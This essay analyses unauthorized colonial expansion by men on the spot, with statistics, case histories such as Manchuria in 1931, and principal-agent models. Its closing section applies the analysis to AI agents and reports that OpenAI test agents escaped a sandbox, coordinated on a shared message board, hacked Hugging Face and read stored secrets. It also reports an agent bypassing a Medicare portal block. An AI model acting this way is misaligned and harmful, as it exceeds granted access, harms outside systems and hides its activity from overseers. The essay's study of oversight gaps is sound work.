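| Considerable foreign risk | −14.0 | 5.5 |
| Each later year | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each extra 1,000 km from the capital | about 0 | about 1 |
| Part of a wider war | +2.6 | 6.7 |
| Annexation by diplomacy, not conquest | −9.2 | 6.2 |
| Expanding state was a democracy | −2.6 | 5.9 |

The standard error measures uncertainty, and the true value probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For the telegraph, that range is roughly 9 to 38 points. The regression also includes the expanding state's relative power and its ability to collect information about its own population, but only the telegraph and foreign risk made a clear difference.

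Inadvertent acquisitions were on average 7,040 kilometres from the capital, compared with 5,519 for intentional ones. This difference no longer matters in the regression, as one would expect if distance encouraged disobedience mainly by delaying messages. But the estimate for distance is imprecise, with a standard error of about ten points for a difference of 10,000 kilometres, so distance could have had a moderate effect of its own that went undetected.

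Anderson repeated the analysis with a different statistical model, other measures of democracy, and separate controls for each great power and each region. The telegraph result held up every time. The result for foreign risk disappeared when he controlled for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 inadvertent acquisitions took place.

### Seizing territory and keeping it

Anderson's theory divides inadvertent expansion into two steps. A man on the spot seizes territory without orders, and ministers then decide whether to keep it. Weak control by the capital makes the seizure more likely and, according to *Inadvertent Expansion*, also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when somebody else will bear the consequences. An officer who expects his government to rescue him can attack with fewer troops than he would otherwise need.

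Once an officer has taken a territory, three pressures push ministers towards keeping it. One is that he has already spent the men and money needed to take it. Suppose a province is worth 80 to the government, and would cost 60 to conquer and 50 to govern. A minister would not order the conquest, because the total cost of 110 is more than the province is worth. But once an officer has conquered it, the minister has only the 50 left to pay and gains 30 by keeping it. The minister can therefore oppose the conquest beforehand and accept it afterwards without changing his mind about what the province is worth.

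The other two pressures are domestic politics and national honour. Newspapers, the opposition and the officer's friends may demand support for him, and ministers may fear that withdrawal will make the country look weak. Men on the spot knew this and exploited it. When Cecil Rhodes prepared in 1890 to occupy what became Rhodesia, he recruited young men from influential families so that London would feel obliged to rescue them if they got into trouble.

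The main pressure in the other direction is the risk of foreign trouble, such as economic isolation, war with a strong regional state or a crisis with another great power. Governments often accepted such risks in wars they had planned themselves. Anderson argues that they were less willing to accept them for an agent's conquest, because they had not chosen its time or place and had not prepared for it.

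*Inadvertent Expansion* recounts that Chancellor Otto von Bismarck kept the territories that the German adventurer Carl Peters annexed in East Africa in 1885, when the risk was low and there was pressure at home to accept them. Peters later annexed more territory through Kenya and Uganda. Kaiser Wilhelm II was keener on colonies than Bismarck, but he gave up this new territory in 1890 to avoid a conflict with Britain. In 1893 President Grover Cleveland turned down Hawaii, where an American consular official had helped to organize a coup, mainly because he did not want it rather than because of the risk.

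The pooled data seem to support this part of the theory, since 9 per cent of risky acquisitions were inadvertent, compared with 32 per cent of other acquisitions. But the data include only territory that governments kept, so they cannot show how often risk made a government give territory back. The difference may also exist because officers avoided risky targets or because governments reserved the most dangerous conquests for themselves. The paired cases are better evidence for the theory because they include cases in which governments refused to keep territory.

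The measure of risk is also rather formal, based on such things as whether the territory belonged to a regional power or bordered a great power. Manchuria in 1931 counts as risky, although no foreign power intervened. The French acquisition of Tonkin in 1883 led to a war with China but is not on Anderson's list of risky inadvertent cases.

Paul MacDonald, another political scientist, had already described much the same thing as "autonomous expansion". *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes his definition of it as the growth of "overseas empires without prior authorization or approval" from officials at home. Read literally, this definition excludes Jackson and Chernyaev, who advanced by land. Anderson prefers "inadvertent" to stress how little control the leaders had. The word suits Gorchakov, who did not want Chimkent, better than Chernyaev, who did. Neither term fits a minister who deliberately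 left his orders vague.

### Did the telegraph cause the difference?

The most serious problem is that the list contains only successes, because seizures that the capital quickly cancelled often left little trace in the records. Anderson thinks unauthorized seizures were more likely than planned ones to fail or be rejected, so 22 per cent is probably too low.

That may be right about the total, but the missing failures could also distort the comparison between territories with and without a telegraph. Officers might, for example, have made 40 unauthorized seizures where there was a telegraph and 50 where there was none. If governments cancelled 30 of the first group and five of the second, 10 and 45 would remain, as in Anderson's data. In that case the telegraph would have helped governments reverse seizures but done little to prevent them.

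The telegraph could also have changed who authorized a conquest without preventing it. If Auckland had had a telegraph, he would probably have invaded Afghanistan with London's permission, and the Afghans would have been no better off. A fall in the share of unauthorized conquests is therefore poor evidence that conquest became rarer.

The telegraph brought journalists and merchants as well as faster orders. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010) describes how cable companies relied on shipping firms, traders and news agencies to cover their costs. Reuters opened an office in Bombay in 1866, and in Singapore and Hong Kong two years later. A place with a telegraph station was therefore likely to have people who could tell London what its officials were doing, as Reuters did when it reported Queensland's claim to New Guinea. The regression cannot separate the effect of this independent news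 from that of faster orders.

Anderson's measure also treats all the years before the telegraph alike, although steamers had already made the mail much faster. Controlling for the passage of time only roughly corrects for this, because mail to some places sped up much earlier than mail to others. A better test would use the time a governor needed to get a reply.

Some of the codings are also doubtful. Ministers had decided on the annexation of Lower Burma (1852) and the protectorates over Tonkin (1883) and Papua (1884) before anyone proclaimed them. Britain did not annex Zululand until eight years after Frere's invasion.

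Papua also shows a weakness in the telegraph measure, which records whether the territory taken had a station, not whether the agent's base did. New Guinea counts as unconnected, but McIlwraith planned Queensland's claim to it in Brisbane, which had a telegraph to London.

The main result holds despite these doubts. If all four cases counted as intentional, the share of acquisitions in places without a telegraph that were inadvertent would fall only from 38 to 34 per cent. The ten inadvertent acquisitions in places with a telegraph may even overstate how often inadvertent expansion happened there. Six of them were German colonies that Britain, France and Japan seized during the First World War, and Japan's capture of three island groups in October 1914 counts as three cases.

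If the regression is right and the telegraph caused the whole difference, a station in each of the 120 unconnected territories would have prevented about 28 inadvertent acquisitions. That is about half of the 55, but only a ninth of all the acquisitions Anderson classified. The estimate is uncertain, and the number could be anywhere from about 11 to 45. Slow communication was therefore probably an important cause of unauthorized expansion, but a much smaller cause of expansion as a whole.

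### What a telegram could do

Headrick's evidence from India shows how much the first telegraph lines improved control within a colony. In 1854 Dalhousie, the governor-general, wrote that his government had exchanged messages between Calcutta and Bombay in less than a day, which would once have taken a month. He called this "a political reinforcement". If Ellenborough had wanted to restrain Napier, such a line to Sind would have let him question Napier every day.

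London gained less from the first lines to India than from the submarine cable of 1870. In the 1860s, telegrams took an average of more than six days through the Ottoman Empire and more than seventeen through Russia and Persia. Clerks who knew little English copied the messages from one line to the next and often garbled them. The British government also worried about sending secrets through so many foreign offices. The submarine cable cut the time from London to Bombay to six hours, and by the end of the century most telegrams took an hour or two.

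The cost of telegrams limited how much anyone could explain by wire. Twenty words on the early lines to India cost £2 17s., so a thousand-word dispatch would have cost more than £142. Even after the cable opened, the only private customers who could afford to telegraph India were wealthy. A minister could wire a short order, but it made sense to post the background and arguments, as Derby did with his questions about New Guinea.

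Ministers also learned from a telegram only what its author chose to include. *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes a historian of Russian Central Asia who thought local officers drew their real power from a "monopoly of information". The telegraph let ministers question an officer sooner, but they still needed another source to check his answers.

Faster messages also let governments interfere in decisions that a commander on the spot understood better. During the Crimean War of the 1850s, land lines and short submarine cables connected London and Paris with the armies fighting Russia, and according to Headrick, both governments used them to intervene in military operations. A minister with a telegraph might know as little about a distant colony as Normanby had known about New Zealand, but be more tempted to give orders. The cable could therefore prevent unauthorized wars but also lead to worse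 decisions.

### Manchuria, 1931

The Japanese conquest of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, is the clearest case of an army ignoring orders that arrived quickly. After defeating Russia in 1905, Japan took over the lease of a small territory on the Manchurian coast and a railway running inland. The Kwantung Army, with about 10,400 men, guarded both. Two of its staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, wanted to take the whole of Manchuria for its resources, which they expected Japan to need in a future war with the West. *Inadvertent Expansion* traces their serious planning to July 1929. In 1931 Ishiwara wrote that the army could create an incident and "force the nation to go along".

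The government in Tokyo had a policy of not intervening in China, and it had plenty of warning. On 4 September 1931 the Foreign Ministry received a telegram about a plot among young officers of the Kwantung Army. On the 11th Emperor Hirohito questioned the war minister, General Minami Jiro, about discipline in the army. On the 15th the consul general at Mukden, the main city of southern Manchuria, telegraphed that the army was assembling troops and bringing out munitions.

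That day the War Ministry sent a general, Tatekawa Yoshitsugu, to stop the plot, although Tokyo could have telegraphed an order. The telegraph helped the conspirators more than the government, because an accomplice at army headquarters used it to warn Itagaki: "Plot discovered. Tatekawa coming; strike first". The plotters brought their attack forward from 27 to 18 September. When Tatekawa arrived that day, Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where he drank until he passed out.

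At 10.20 that night, a Japanese lieutenant set off an explosion on the railway near Mukden. The army blamed Chinese troops and attacked their barracks. The cabinet met at eight the next morning and decided to contain the fighting, and Minami sent the order at six that evening. By then the Kwantung Army had already taken Mukden and reached Changchun, at the northern end of the railway. But most of Manchuria was still in Chinese hands, so the order came early enough to have prevented most of the conquest.

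On 23 September the cabinet told the army to stay out of northern Manchuria, but in November the army disobeyed and moved on Tsitsihar, in the north. The prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijiro, had admitted the day after the explosion that he was "quite powerless to restrain the military". Ishiwara apparently threatened by telegram that the army would separate from Japan if the government kept interfering.

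Wakatsuki was powerless mainly because of Japan's constitution and violent politics. The army answered to the emperor, not the cabinet, and a war minister could bring down a government by resigning. Officers plotted coups in March and October 1931, and the October plan included murdering Wakatsuki. The press and public strongly supported the invasion. *When Fascism Met Empire* (Young 2017) describes the army as using terror at home while taking control of Japan's sphere of influence in China from civilians, such as those who ran the railway.

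The cabinet had feared a Soviet attack and economic sanctions. Neither came, which weakened the case for withdrawal. Wakatsuki's government fell in December, and in March 1932 the army set up a state called Manchukuo, which it controlled. The new prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, favoured a firmer policy in Manchuria, but he wrote of his worry that the conquest might teach officers to expect their superiors to "finally give ex post facto approval to all matters". Officers murdered him in May. Ishiwara received a decoration and an early promotion, and Itagaki later became war minister.

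The Italian government had faced a similar problem in 1919, when the writer Gabriele D'Annunzio led disaffected soldiers into Fiume, a port on the Adriatic. Much of the Italian army helped him despite direct orders from Rome. But the United States, Britain and France refused to let Italy have the city, and in November 1920 the Italian government signed a treaty that made Fiume independent. In both countries ministers could send orders quickly but could not count on the army to obey them.

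### Unauthorized attacks since 1950

Manchuria was the last inadvertent acquisition by a great power on Anderson's list. He suggests that better communications and stronger civilian control over armies have largely ended the practice among great powers. Both probably helped, but his list has only four acquisitions after 1945, too few to show this for recent decades. Even if 22 per cent of great-power acquisitions were still inadvertent, the expected number among those four would be less than one.

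The political scientists Dan Altman and Melissa Lee have data on smaller states and on failed attempts at conquest. *Inadvertent Expansion* reports their estimate that the military may have acted without orders from civilian leaders in about one in five attempted conquests since 1950. In April 1983, for example, Nigerian troops under General Muhammadu Buhari seized islands in Lake Chad from Chad against the orders of Nigeria's president. In June 1984 the head of the Thai army ordered the capture of disputed villages on the border with Laos, apparently without the prime minister's permission.

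One in five is close to Anderson's 22 per cent, but the figures measure different things. Anderson counted territory that great powers took and kept, while Altman and Lee counted attempts to take territory by states of any size, many of them involving small pieces of land. Their estimate suggests that unauthorized conquest survived radio and the telephone, but not that it is as common as it was in the nineteenth century. *Inadvertent Expansion* attributes the recent cases mainly to weak governments and poor civilian control of the military.

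The war in eastern Ukraine may have begun in a similar way. In April 2014 Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, crossed the border with 52 lightly armed men and seized buildings in the city of Slovyansk. The historian Mark Galeotti thinks he acted without Moscow's approval and apparently against its orders. Russia sent about 6,500 troops that August. Girkin later claimed to have started the war, but he had reason to exaggerate his importance, and the Russian government had reason to deny sending him.

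## Models of delegation, accomplished facts and later approval

Ministers who opposed expansion still gave their governors wide powers and often kept what the governors took. A sensible minister might do both, even though it can look like weakness or hypocrisy. Three small models explain why, using numbers that are only illustrative.

### When to let the governor decide

Suppose a minister in London has to decide how many regiments to keep on a distant frontier. The right number goes up or down by one each month, at random. The minister would choose correctly with current news, but his information is out of date by the time the governor carries out his order. The governor can see the frontier, but he always wants two more regiments than the right number.

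The loss from a wrong decision is measured as the square of the error, so one large mistake matters more than several small ones. If the monthly changes have a variance of s, an order based on news that is L months old by the time it arrives has an average loss of s × L. A decision by a governor with a bias of b always has a loss of b². The minister should delegate to the governor whenever s × L is greater than b². Here s is 1 and b is 2, so he should delegate if the round trip takes more than four months.

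| Round trip | Loss if the minister decides | Loss if the governor decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 months (Calcutta, 1820) | 8.4 | 4 | Governor |
| 2.3 months (Calcutta, 1860) | 2.3 | 4 | Minister |

The governor is equally biased in both years, but faster mail makes it worth controlling him. The round-trip times here are twice the one-way lag and leave out the time letters spent waiting in offices. Including that time could make delegation the better choice again.

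The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the general problem in the 1970s. In his version, the principal sets limits and lets the agent choose within them. Suppose the minister knows only that the right number lies between zero and ten, with every value equally likely, and that the governor always wants two more than the right number. The minister does best by letting the governor choose anything up to eight. The governor then chooses eight whenever the right number is six or more, and eight is the average of the right numbers in those cases. The limit cuts the average squared error from 4 to about 2.9. Francis Bernard's instructions in Massachusetts set a limit of this kind by letting him cancel small fines but not large ones.

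The minister could also ask the governor for a report and then decide for himself. Wouter Dessein, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), finds that the minister usually does better to delegate the decision, provided that their aims do not differ too much relative to the minister's uncertainty. A governor who wants more regiments has reason to exaggerate the danger, so the minister discounts the report and loses some true information along with the exaggeration. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the minister worse off, unless the conflict between the two is extreme.

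Colonial ministers had reasons to be wary of this advice. *Accept or Reject* reports a contrasting result for decisions to approve or refuse a project, and an annexation is more like such a decision than like choosing how many regiments to send. It also notes that asking for advice works better than delegating when the principal is unsure of the agent's bias. In the regiments example, if the governor is equally likely to share the minister's aims or to want four regiments too many, the average loss from delegating rises from 4 to 8. Delegation is then barely worthwhile even with a round trip of 8.4 months.

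### The right to decide and real control

A minister can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal who does not understand a question approves the agent's plan because his own choice might be worse. Suppose a minister has one chance in five of learning enough to choose for himself, and the governor has four chances in five. The minister's own plan then goes ahead 20 per cent of the time and the governor's 64 per cent. In the remaining 16 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

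Superiors are more likely to give approval without proper checking when a matter is urgent or they are overloaded. Having several superiors can also help an agent who knows how to play them off against each other, as Wellesley did with ministers and directors.

An agent whose aims differ from his superior's has reason to withhold information, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. Napier's failure to forward Outram's notes fits this well. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without formally modelling it, that such an agent might delay a proposal until his superior has little time to examine it. Frere did something similar in 1878 when he telegraphed about the boundary award but left out his demand that the Zulu king disband his army.

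In the model, however, closer control makes the agent put less effort into learning about local conditions, because he expects to get his way less often. A governor who knows that London will overrule him by telegraph has less reason to study the frontier, so even a minister who can send orders by cable might sensibly leave some decisions to him.

### Keeping what they would have refused

In the second model, a minister learns that an officer has taken territory without permission. Taking the territory cost 7, and it is worth 4 to the minister after running costs. He would lose 2 in prestige by giving it up.

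| Situation | Take or keep it | Refuse or return it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conquest | 4 − 7 = −3 | 0 |
| After the conquest | 4 | −2 |
| After the conquest, with a foreign risk of 8 | 4 − 8 = −4 | −2 |

Once the officer has spent the 7, the minister ignores it when deciding whether to keep the territory, and he gives the territory back if the risk of foreign trouble is large enough. Both results match Anderson's theory, which his cases broadly support.

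The loss of prestige from withdrawing has two further effects. The minister would keep a territory worth −1, which loses money every year, because returning it would lose him 2 in prestige. He would also finish a conquest that had hardly begun. If the officer has spent 2 of the 7, the remaining cost is 5, so finishing brings the minister a net −1, compared with −2 for withdrawing. An officer therefore only has to begin a conquest in a way that makes withdrawal embarrassing before he tells London about it. After Isandlwana, Frere's invasion of Zululand made it embarrassing to withdraw.

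Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement in companies, which they call contingent delegation. A manager can start a project without approval, and his superior can stop it later, but only at a large loss. The superior therefore steps in only when letting the project continue would cause a larger one. A company may choose this arrangement because it encourages initiative.

### The officer's gamble

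An officer who attacks without orders can expect a title or promotion if he wins and disgrace if he loses. In the third model, he attacks when the chance of success times the reward exceeds the chance of failure times the punishment. With a reward of 10 and a punishment of 5, he needs more than one chance in three. He ignores the risk to soldiers' lives and the cost to taxpayers, so he may accept odds that a minister would refuse.

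Selective ratification encourages the officer because it gives him the full reward for success and punishes him only for failure. If ministers also punished successful disobedience, he would have nothing to gain, and they would not need to punish it every time to deter him. Suppose that after some successes they return the conquest and give the victor the same punishment of 5 as for failure. Officers who are more likely to win are harder to deter in this way. One with a 40 per cent chance of winning would hold back if ministers did this after more than one success in six, while one with an 80 per cent chance would hold back only if they did it after more than seven in twelve.

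Some ministers may have been content with officers' disobedience. If Indian taxpayers bear a conquest's cost of 7, a minister in London gains 4 from a success and can blame the officer for a failure, so he has good reason to leave his orders vague. If the cost falls on his own budget, he loses 3 on every conquest he keeps, and his tolerance is harder to explain as a deliberate policy. Historians who want to know whether a minister secretly welcomed disobedience should therefore find out who paid for the conquest.

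### Why a promise never to ratify is hard to keep

A minister could try to stop the gamble by announcing that he will return every unauthorized conquest. When the next one arrives, keeping his word leaves him with −2 instead of 4, a loss of 6. Each later conquest he deters leaves him 3 better off. He must therefore deter more than two to come out ahead, and by then he may have left office. Governors can work this out too, so they may not believe him.

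Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for intervening only when a matter is important. Colonial secretaries were poorly placed to do this because they changed so often. Glenelg's return of the Xhosa land, for example, did not stop Sir Harry Smith from annexing much of it again under a later minister. The legal rule against ratifying only part of a bargain did not help either, since it seems not to have covered conquests.

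### Punishing failure

Harsher punishment for failure would deter more officers from attacking, but it can make a losing war last longer. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, study a head of government who knows more than the citizens about a foreign war. The citizens cannot tell whether starting it was wise, so they judge him by the result. Judging by results discourages reckless wars, but citizens sometimes remove a leader who made the best decision he could. In what Downs and Rocke call gambling for resurrection, a leader who is losing may fight on even when well-informed citizens would want him to stop, because peace would cost him his office.

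The officer in the third model will start a war only if his chance of winning is better than one in three. Once he is losing, he faces the same punishment of 5 whether he stops or fights on and loses, so any chance of victory is worth taking. Selective ratification tempts him to start the war by rewarding success, while the certainty of punishment for failure tempts him to continue it. Slow mail makes the temptation to continue more dangerous because his superiors cannot quickly order him to stop.

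Lord Chelmsford had an incentive of this kind after Isandlwana, when he attacked at Ulundi before Wolseley could take over. But London also wanted a victory by then, so a better-informed government would not necessarily have ended the war.

In *Rulers and Generals*, Kedziora and Stone (2009) model a general whose dismissal can lead to prison or death. The general receives a private signal about whether it is a good time to attack. A competent general reads it correctly, but an incompetent one does no better than chance. The ruler does not know which kind of general he has and can learn only from the results of battles. If the punishment is severe enough, generals ignore their signals. A general with a good reputation avoids battle, since a defeat might expose him as incompetent. One whom the ruler already doubts attacks whether or not the time is right, because he will lose his command if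 he does nothing.

Chernyaev's second assault on Tashkent, eight months after the first failed, looks a little like this, though he had stronger motives than fear and faced nothing worse than disgrace. The mild treatment of officials such as Elliot may have encouraged disobedience. But the threat of prison could have made others too timid to act in a real emergency, or too frightened to admit that a war was going badly.

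Better information might not end such gambles. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) build a model in which everyone knows the state of the war. A leader may still gamble because his supporters cannot commit to keeping him if he loses, or to withholding their reward if he wins. Suppose he needs a result of at least 50 to stay in office, and a settlement would give him 40. A gamble with equal chances of 20 and 60 has the same average but gives him an even chance of staying in office, so he prefers it. Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's First World War decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which its leaders knew would probably bring in the United States.

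The ministers who promised not to ratify conquests had a similar commitment problem. Downs and Rocke's explanation implies that a telegraph should help, because it reduces what only the agent knows. If Goemans and Fey's explanation applies, the telegraph will help only if ministers use it to stop the officer before he attacks, because they will still want to reward success afterwards, however quickly they hear of it.

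### Surprising another state

Political scientists have mostly studied the fait accompli as something one state does to another. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about bargaining under the threat of war, described the advantage of leaving the other side the last clear chance to avoid a collision. A state that has already occupied an island can sit still, while its rival has to decide whether to start fighting. Schelling also described how people wear down a commitment by small steps, like a child told to stay out of the water who starts by putting his feet in.

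The title of *Salami Tactics* (2021) refers to repeated small gains, any of which may lead to more. The methods include widening a patrol route, building fortifications and occupying land. Some of these steps cannot be reversed without a direct military confrontation.

Schelling's account explains why a completed seizure is hard to undo, but the two states could still save themselves trouble by agreeing on terms in advance. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Ahmer Tarar attributes their failure to do so to a commitment problem. Suppose a harbour is worth 6 to the state that wants it, which would lose 1 by taking it undefended but 8 by taking it from a garrison. The owner could offer that state most of the harbour's value in exchange for leaving it alone. But if the other state waits for the deal, the owner can send a garrison and withdraw the offer. Since the owner cannot convincingly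 promise to leave the harbour undefended, the other state takes it now. Raffles had a similar reason to hurry in 1819, because the Dutch might have occupied Singapore first.

*Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (The National Interest, 2018) reports that Dan Altman found 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory by fait accompli, but only 13 in which a publicly declared threat made another state give territory up. These counts include only successes, so they do not show which method is more likely to work. They also leave out private threats, and the seizure of a small outpost counts the same as that of a whole province.

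Altman has since collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to a summary by the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, he found that large conquests have become less common since 1945, while seizures of small areas have continued. States now tend to seize a small area and then try to avoid a war, though some have misjudged the response and started one.

### Surprising one's own government

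The doctoral dissertation *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* defines a fait accompli as a unilateral change to the status quo in an ongoing dispute. A governor who surprised his ministers by taking a place was often not in a dispute with them, because they had never considered whether they wanted it.

A state that seizes land from a rival usually wants a gain too small for the rival to fight over, whereas a man on the spot needs one valuable enough for his government to keep. His ministers also have a reason to accept his act that a rival government lacks, because they get something in return for the trouble he causes, while the rival only loses land.

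Ministers also have two options that a foreign government lacks. They can order the man on the spot to withdraw, which undoes his act without a fight if his troops obey, as the Japanese army in Manchuria did not. Or they can dismiss him and keep the land, as the British eventually did in Sind, where the East India Company's directors recalled Ellenborough.

Many men on the spot surprised both their own government and a foreign one, as Raffles did at Singapore and Jackson did in Florida. Hastings and Adams then used these actions as bargaining points against the foreign government. A government may therefore find an unauthorized seizure more useful than one it has to defend as its own policy.

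### What the models leave out

All three models include gains and losses to ministers and officers, but not to the people who live in the territory, who lose their land or their lives. A minister would keep a conquest worth 4 to him even if their losses were far greater.

The delegation model also assumes that the governor does not control events on the frontier, but settlers and troops from his own colony often caused the disorder he reported. If he can create the emergencies that make old orders useless, slow communication is a weaker reason to trust him with discretion.

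*Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models organizations in which people enjoy making decisions for their own sake. Subordinates then make more biased decisions, but badly informed superiors may also keep decisions that they should delegate. A minister with a new telegraph line might interfere because he enjoys deciding, even when he would do better to leave the matter to the governor.

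The most serious omission concerns governors who sincerely disagreed with their ministers and were right. The delegation model treats every extra regiment the governor wants as bias. Suppose he wants two more, but one is for a danger the minister would also take seriously if he could see it. The governor's real bias is then only 1, and the loss from delegating falls from 4 to 1. The minister should now leave the decision to him even when a reply takes only 2.3 months. But a minister in London might not be able to tell a governor who saw a real danger from one who merely wanted a war, because both could send the same letter.

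Men in the same place could disagree about a danger, so being near it did not guarantee that a governor judged it correctly. Outram and Napier disagreed in Sind, and Bulwer and Frere disagreed about the Zulus until the autumn of 1878.

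## AI agents that act faster than their overseers can check

An order reaches an AI agent in a second, but the agent can take hundreds of actions while somebody works out what its last few meant. Lag is therefore better measured by how much an agent can do between effective human checks than by how long a message takes to arrive. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and somebody reviews its work every hour. If the reviewer always notices a serious problem, the lag is at most 600 actions. If the reviewer notices it only one time in four, the agent takes about 2,400 actions, on average, before anybody catches it, and if the reviewer approves everything, the review never catches it.

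### Nine days in July

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, nine days after the first breach.

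OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had set up a shared message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents produced in about five days. At thirty seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or nearly fifteen working weeks, to read them all. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the agents gained administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours.

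OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to the agents, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
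| 5 July | After the agents' activity crashes a shared service, staff open a security incident |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11 July | The agents first breach Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity on its own systems |
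| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took eight days to detect a problem after the first breach of Hugging Face, and the alert concerned OpenAI's own network. But it had detected similar behaviour weeks earlier, so the longer delay was in understanding it. The leaders who handled the crash in early July did not know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen an agent using one in May. Monroe's ministers had likewise glanced at Jackson's letter about seizing Florida and put it aside.

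OpenAI reported the breach quickly once it understood what had happened, but a full explanation took longer. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) listed what was still unexplained. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

Staff had fourteen days between the alert of 27 June and the first breach of Hugging Face, ample time for an order to stop the tests. By 19 July they had much less time. The first attempt to stop the tests came five and a half hours after that day's alert, which would have been remarkably fast by the standards of colonial government, but in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of OpenAI's own machines.

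No independent party has confirmed how OpenAI responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at the company, give a longer period, starting on 26 June, but also say that OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope.

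Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two other AI developers, Anthropic and Meta, have since said that their models also broke into real systems during testing.

### Twelve weeks in Australia

In June another OpenAI agent was looking up medical spending figures during an internal test. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

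This happened on 18 June by American time (19 June in Australia), and OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. As with the East India Company's letters, the delay was mostly in offices. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes emails that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. The company then took at least another 29 days to write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

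The breach went undetected for weeks because nobody was looking for it. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed old tests after the Hugging Face attack. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect it.

OpenAI attributed its delay in reporting the breach, between August and September, to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, conceded at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that waiting to understand the breach first was a mistake. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him saying it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

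He was right, because a full explanation takes time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a thorough investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The victim needs those basic facts first, because an agency can fix a security hole in its website without knowing why an AI agent used it.

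### What people miss when they check

People often overlook faults in work that appears to be finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 participants to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite a silent defect. The researchers recorded what participants did on screen and where they looked, and asked them about their judgements.

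Participants readily identified the faulty work when a check failed, but when no check flagged the defect, they often missed it and still felt highly confident. Many had tested or inspected the code, but with general checks that could not reveal the fault. Others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. A company that only counts how often its staff review an agent's work would learn little about whether they are catching defects.

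The same researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that once a system is doing a good job, "I become mindless". Another became careful again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. These are small groups, and professional reviewers with more at stake might do better, though they would also have far more to read. But the pattern fits what happened at OpenAI, where staff let a test continue after an alert and took the affected service offline only after it had crashed.

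Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewers get worse with practice. A person who has to approve one step after another develops "approval fatigue" and stops reading closely. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they lose the skills they would need to take over from it. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, and the evidence on AI agents is still early. If the argument is correct, a company that requires human approval of every action may have less real oversight than one that requires it rarely.

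### Where to put the checks

One remedy is to require approval only before actions that nobody can undo, much as suspending clauses kept some colonial laws from taking effect until the Crown approved them. A check is worth making when the chance of harm, multiplied by the loss that would remain after any repair, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a review costs $5 of somebody's time. If an agent edits a file that has a backup, there might be a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake that costs $20 to fix. The expected loss is 20 cents, so the agent should go ahead. If it sends customers' records to another company, there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $1,000, so somebody should review it first.

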